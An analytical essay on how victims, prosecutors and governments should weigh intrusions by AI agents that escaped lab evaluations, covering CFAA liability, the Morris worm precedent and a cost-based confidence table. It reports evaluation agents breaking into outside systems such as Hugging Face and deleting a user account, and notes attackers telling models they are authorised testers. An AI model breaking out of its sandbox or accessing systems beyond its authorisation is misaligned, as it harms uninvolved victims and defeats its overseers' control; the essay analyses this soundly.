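Research mostly suggests that cyberattacks do not easily lead to escalation. In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with the same effects. Also in 2019, Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argued that hacking is a poor tool for escalation because attacks take a long time to prepare and their effects are uncertain.

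These findings are about typical cases, but Solar Sunrise shows that an intrusion can come at a bad moment. An agent that strayed into a military network during a standoff over Taiwan would be much more dangerous than the averages suggest. In ordinary times, wrongly blaming a Chinese lab is more likely to lead to sanctions on the lab and restrictions on Chinese models. Both are serious, and governments rarely lift them quickly.

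Schneier's hypothetical also involves both a Chinese model and a Chinese company, which an investigator would have to consider separately. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so if the attacker rather than the defender had used it, its Chinese origin would have been almost no evidence of who was running it.

### When an attack passes for a test

The opposite error, mistaking an attack for an escaped evaluation, first of all delays the response. Check Point Research's bulletin of 20 July describes attackers who used the Spirals ransomware against an IT company in South Asia and encrypted its network less than 24 hours after first gaining access. If the company had taken the attack for an evaluation and waited a day for AI labs to reply, it would have lost its systems in the meantime.

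Nobody has published a case in which a victim ended its response because it mistook a hostile agent for a test. The nearest parallel is OpenAI's decision in June to let a run continue after tracing an alert to that run.

Attackers could also escape blame by passing off an intrusion as a test that went wrong. They already tell AI models that they are authorised testers, and they would gain a lot if victims and prosecutors believed it too. A dishonest company could use an agent to steal a competitor's files and, if caught, blame a faulty sandbox.

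Honest but careless labs benefit as well. Richard Werner, a consultant at Trend Micro, argues in TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch* that "The AI acted on its own" is true but irrelevant to who is responsible. Nobody would accept that excuse from a bank whose fraud software had frozen every customer's account. He says a company that builds an autonomous system, tests it with fewer restrictions and fails to contain it has made three decisions and must answer for all of them. Restarting the evaluations on 7 July was a decision, although failing to contain a system isn't quite one.

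The remaining harm may fall on the victim. Hugging Face is well known, and OpenAI gave it help and access to restricted models. The company whose user account Claude deleted, or the maintainer who spent a day and a half dealing with AISI's agent, has much less influence. If everyone agrees the intrusion was only a test, prosecutors may have no crime to charge, and such a victim may find it hard to sue. How hard depends partly on how the law defines intent.

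### Whether an escaped test can be a crime

Schneier also asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and how the incident differed from the Morris worm, "also an experiment that escaped the lab."

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. He wanted to demonstrate how weak the security of these networks was. The worm was supposed to spread quietly, so Morris had it check whether each computer already held a copy. In case an administrator faked the result, it would install itself anyway one time in seven. This was often enough that computers filled up with copies and crashed. Morris had not expected this, and he had a friend send out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm. Dealing with it cost each affected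 site between $200 and more than $53,000.

The law at the time punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes a loss. Morris argued that the government also had to prove he intended to cause the loss. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court disagreed, holding that "intentionally" applied only to the access. Morris had clearly meant the worm to enter computers where he had no account. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

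Congress has since rewritten the law, and the parts that matter here treat access and damage separately.

| Provision | State of mind about access | State of mind about damage |
|---|---|---|
| § 1030(a)(2), obtaining information | Intentional | No damage needed |
| § 1030(a)(5)(A), sending harmful code | Knowingly sending the code | Intentional |
| § 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentional | Reckless |
| § 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentional | None required, but there must be damage and loss |

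Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, make the case for liability in *AI Gone Rogue*. They argue that setting a highly capable model to exploit vulnerabilities with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside could be reckless. They rely on Morris, whose program also spread without further instructions, and on *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a court let owners' claim go ahead after a carmaker's remote software update caused unintended damage.

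The events at OpenAI strengthen this argument. By 7 July its staff knew that agents in these evaluations had broken into the company's own package mirror, but they restarted the tests. A prosecutor could argue that somebody who releases such agents again knows roughly what they will do. American courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it.

The argument against liability is that recklessness in § 1030(a)(5)(B) applies only to the damage. The access must still be intentional, and no person at OpenAI is known to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face. The two precedents don't resolve this because the access in both was intended. Morris wrote the worm to enter other people's computers, though it spread faster than he intended, and Porsche meant to reach the cars it updated. OpenAI meant its agents to attack targets it had set up itself.

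A reader who replied to Schneier reached much the same conclusion, writing that OpenAI's conduct looked reckless and that the law was not designed for it. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 too, and asks whether releasing such a system negligently or recklessly should be an offence. The firm thinks the agents' actions would probably have broken the American law if a human had carried them out.

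Based on what is publicly known, the argument against liability is stronger because it follows the wording of the law and the reasoning in Morris. It could fail if internal messages showed that someone at OpenAI expected the agents to break into outside companies and went ahead anyway. Anthropic has an even stronger defence because its staff believed the agents were offline.

An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 does not change this. It directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI "to illegally access or damage a computer", but the access must already be illegal.

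Victims can also sue under the CFAA, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year, and the cost of investigating can count toward that amount. But they have to show that somebody violated the CFAA, so they face the same problem with intent. They also can't use the CFAA to sue over negligent software design. An ordinary negligence claim or a settlement may therefore be more promising.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risks and the containment measures before they reduce a model's safeguards, because the record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. Companies should keep these records in any case. But a court would need to check whether the company had carried out the measures it recorded, because otherwise a careless company could use the record to protect itself.

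### How sure to be before acting

The costs of the two errors determine how confident someone should be before acting. Let p be the probability that a belief about the intrusion is true, F the cost of acting on it if it is false, and M the cost of holding back if it is true. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and holding back has one of pM, so acting is better when

p > F / (F + M)

The ratios in the table are illustrative. The belief that has to be true also changes from one action to the next.

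| Action | Belief it depends on | F : M | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate machines, replace credentials | Somebody has entered without permission | 1 : 50 | 2% |
| Ask a lab to check its records | Its agents may have been involved | 1 : 20 | 5% |
| Name the operator in public | This operator ran the agent | 9 : 1 | 90% |
| Sanction or strike back | This operator ran the agent and meant it to break in | 99 : 1 | 99% |

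Containment depends only on whether the access was unauthorised, but it can disrupt the victim's own services. When Nihon Kotsu, Japan's largest taxi operator, shut down its affected systems after a malware attack in July 2026, the shutdown disrupted its dispatching, telephones and bookings. A hospital might reasonably want to be more than 2% sure that access was unauthorised before disconnecting its wards, and it could start by isolating the machines that patients depend on least.

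Privately asking a lab whether an intruding agent is its own does almost no harm if the suspicion is wrong, but a victim currently has to ask each lab separately. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* proposes an exchange through which the major AI and cloud companies would detect and disrupt hostile agents together. If the exchange also took questions from victims, they could learn much sooner whether an intruder was part of someone's evaluation.

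Naming an operator in public needs much more confidence because the victim gains little from doing it early, since it can warn others about the method of attack without giving a name. A false accusation can ruin an innocent company and leaves the real operator with no reason to check its own records. Before naming a lab, a victim should give it a short deadline to search its runs for the intrusion.

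Retaliation requires a judgment about who ran the agents and another about whether the operator intended the intrusion, and the probabilities multiply. Suppose a government is 95% sure that a certain foreign lab ran the agents and, if it did, 60% sure that the lab meant them to break in. The chance that both are true is 57%, which is well short of the threshold, but an official who mentioned only the 95% figure would sound almost certain.

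American law makes no exception for a private victim that hacks back in self-defence. Striking at the machines that were attacking Hugging Face would also have hit an uninvolved customer's container at Modal.

Governments can usually wait to assign blame once the intruder is out. The EU took about six years to blame Turla formally. Before a government imposes a penalty, it should demand the operator's prompts, network settings and transcripts. A refusal is evidence against the operator, but a lab may also refuse because its lawyers told it to.
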